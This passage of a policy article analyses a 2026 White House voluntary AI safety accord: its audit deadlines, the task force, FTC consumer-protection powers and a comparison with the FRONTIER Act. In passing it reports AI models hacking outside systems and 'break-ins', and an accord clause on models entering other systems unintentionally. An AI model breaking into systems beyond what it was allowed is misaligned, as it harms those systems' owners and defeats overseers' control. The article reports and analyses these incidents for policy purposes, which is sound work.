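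Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) pointed out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that some of the promises were not new. Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023, and eight more followed that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). These 15 companies included every signatory of Trump's accord except xAI, and they had already promised outside testing of their models. Microsoft and Amazon signed Biden's commitments but not Trump's accord.

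### What happens if a company breaks it

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The accord has no legal force and sets no penalty. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer whom AFP interviewed, asked, "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" Barbry considered the audit the accord's strongest tool but did not expect it to prevent incidents. He also thought companies could not simply ignore such a code while calls for regulation were growing.

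A company that broke the accord could still face consequences. Officials could look for an existing law to use against it, as they did with Anthropic in June. After an accident, victims could use the broken promise as evidence that the company had been careless. Investors might also object, particularly if the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. But these consequences depend on someone outside the company learning about the breach, and the auditors report to the board.

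### The December deadlines and the task force

The accord gave no dates. On December 3, the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies, and the White House then published deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | Commitment | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team |
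| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company or the auditor confirms it |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Only if the company reports it |

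The dates make the accord more useful because journalists can ask each company in January who its auditor is. But the order of the deadlines is odd, since a company may hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit, and its board committee may review compliance on the day the standards take effect. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also promised only to "aim" for the board meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

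On September 29, Trump said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and on October 4 he announced the task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. He ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, experience relevant to an agreement about auditors and boards. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, who joined the Pentagon in 2025 to run its research and engineering; Scott Kupor, who took over the federal personnel office that year; and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in January 2025. Michael Kratsios of the White House science office also attended the December meeting.

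The task force can call meetings and publicize what companies promise. It has no known power to inspect or fine companies, and Trump could not give it either power without a basis in existing law. By early December, its main public results were the deadlines and a statement on cryptography, in which it repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

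### The FTC and consumer protection law

The FTC, by contrast, can demand documents and testimony. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The inquiry began that summer and reportedly covered safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

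The law behind the inquiry forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Deception roughly means misleading consumers about something that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* counts this authority among the more promising existing powers over frontier AI, along with export controls, the Defense Production Act and conditions on federal funding.

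The FTC might be able to enforce part of the accord. It has long treated a company's failure to follow its own published privacy policy as deception, and it could try the same argument about a published safety promise. The easiest case would be against a company that told customers it had an outside auditor when it did not. It is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise of "robust internal controls."

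This would still be a poor substitute for a safety law. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice. It has to obtain an order first and can then seek fines if the company violates it. A law against deception also gives companies a reason to promise little, because it punishes them for breaking promises. Microsoft and Amazon avoided the risk of such punishment by declining to sign.

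Still, the inquiry supports Trump's claim that the government already has considerable power over AI companies.

### The accord compared with a law

The FRONTIER Act gave Congress a fairly detailed alternative. The table compares the two.

| | White House accord | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | The six companies that signed | All frontier developers above the bill's thresholds, with the heaviest duties on the largest |
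| Who checks | An internal team and an auditor the company chooses | Licensed auditors, with emergency powers for the commerce secretary |
| What companies disclose | Reports to their own boards | Information on catastrophic risks, and reports of incidents |
| Penalty | None | Up to $10 million per violation per day for disobeying an emergency order |

The six signers include the best-known developers, but the agreements still leave a gap in coverage. Microsoft, which is not a signer, builds its own models, and a start-up could build a dangerous one in a few years without signing anything. A law applies to any company that meets its definitions, and it can be drafted to make evasion harder. *The Great American AI Act*, the June draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, defines "affiliate" to include companies that control each other through an intermediary, presumably so that a developer could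 not split itself up to stay below a threshold.

Disclosure may matter even more than the penalty. If the public never learns what an auditor found, customers and Congress can't respond, and there is no basis for the moral pressure that Trump relies on. Listed companies also choose their own financial auditors, but they have to publish the audited accounts, and a federal board inspects the auditors.

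California law still requires companies to report serious incidents, which partly makes up for what the accord lacks. If Congress overrode state AI laws without adding federal duties, oversight would depend much more on the companies' voluntary promises.

### Is speed worth the lack of enforcement?

The accord went from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week, while senators could not agree on a text. It is also easy to revise, since companies can change their controls as soon as they discover a new kind of failure. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that JD Vance also defended working with AI companies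 instead of regulating them.

Supporters of the race argument probably like the four layers mainly because none of them makes a company wait before it trains or releases a model, so China gains no time. But concern about delay can't explain why the accord is so weak in other ways. A company could publish a summary of its audit without slowing its research, and a fine for failing to hire an auditor wouldn't delay a company that hired one.

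The United States and China agreed during Xi's visit to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump said on September 29 that he had not wanted to do more "because we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" Amodei, by contrast, wanted to use the US lead over China to work on safety.

A New York Times investigation published on the day of the signing is perhaps the best evidence against self-policing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the investigation, which found that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. An internal team is not enough if executives can ignore it. The accord partly addresses this, because the team's findings would also go to independent directors, but it is unclear whether directors would delay a profitable product on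 the advice of safety staff. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks.

The accord could also prepare the way for a law. Its last paragraph says that "it may make sense to codify these steps", and by next year Congress might know something about what auditors can find. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) had warned earlier in September that voluntary commitments were never supposed to be permanent, and that relying on them indefinitely could produce a decade of promises without accountability. The record since 2023 supports this worry, since several of the companies that promised Biden outside testing were promising Trump outside auditors three years later. Politicians who dislike regulation can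 also cite the accord as proof that a law is unnecessary. Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

### Does the accord concede that the risk is real?

Two weeks after he called the danger a hoax, Trump signed a document that treats biological and chemical threats as serious enough for a company's board to oversee. Those are mostly risks of misuse, but the clause on models that enter other systems in unintended ways concerns loss of control, at least on the scale of the summer's break-ins. The document is hard to reconcile with his claim that AI doing "all other things bad" was also a hoax.

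The accord's provisions on risk do not mention extinction, which probably made it easier to sign. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu, and Amodei told reporters at the White House that the technology had "very real risks". Huang dismissed such fears but could accept the same text because it does not specify how bad the worst outcome might be.

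Trump conceded much less about what government should do. On the day he signed, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. The four layers are a reasonable response to hacking incidents and some kinds of misuse. But someone who thought a model might kill everyone would also want a person outside the company to be able to stop it, and the accord gives no outsider that power.
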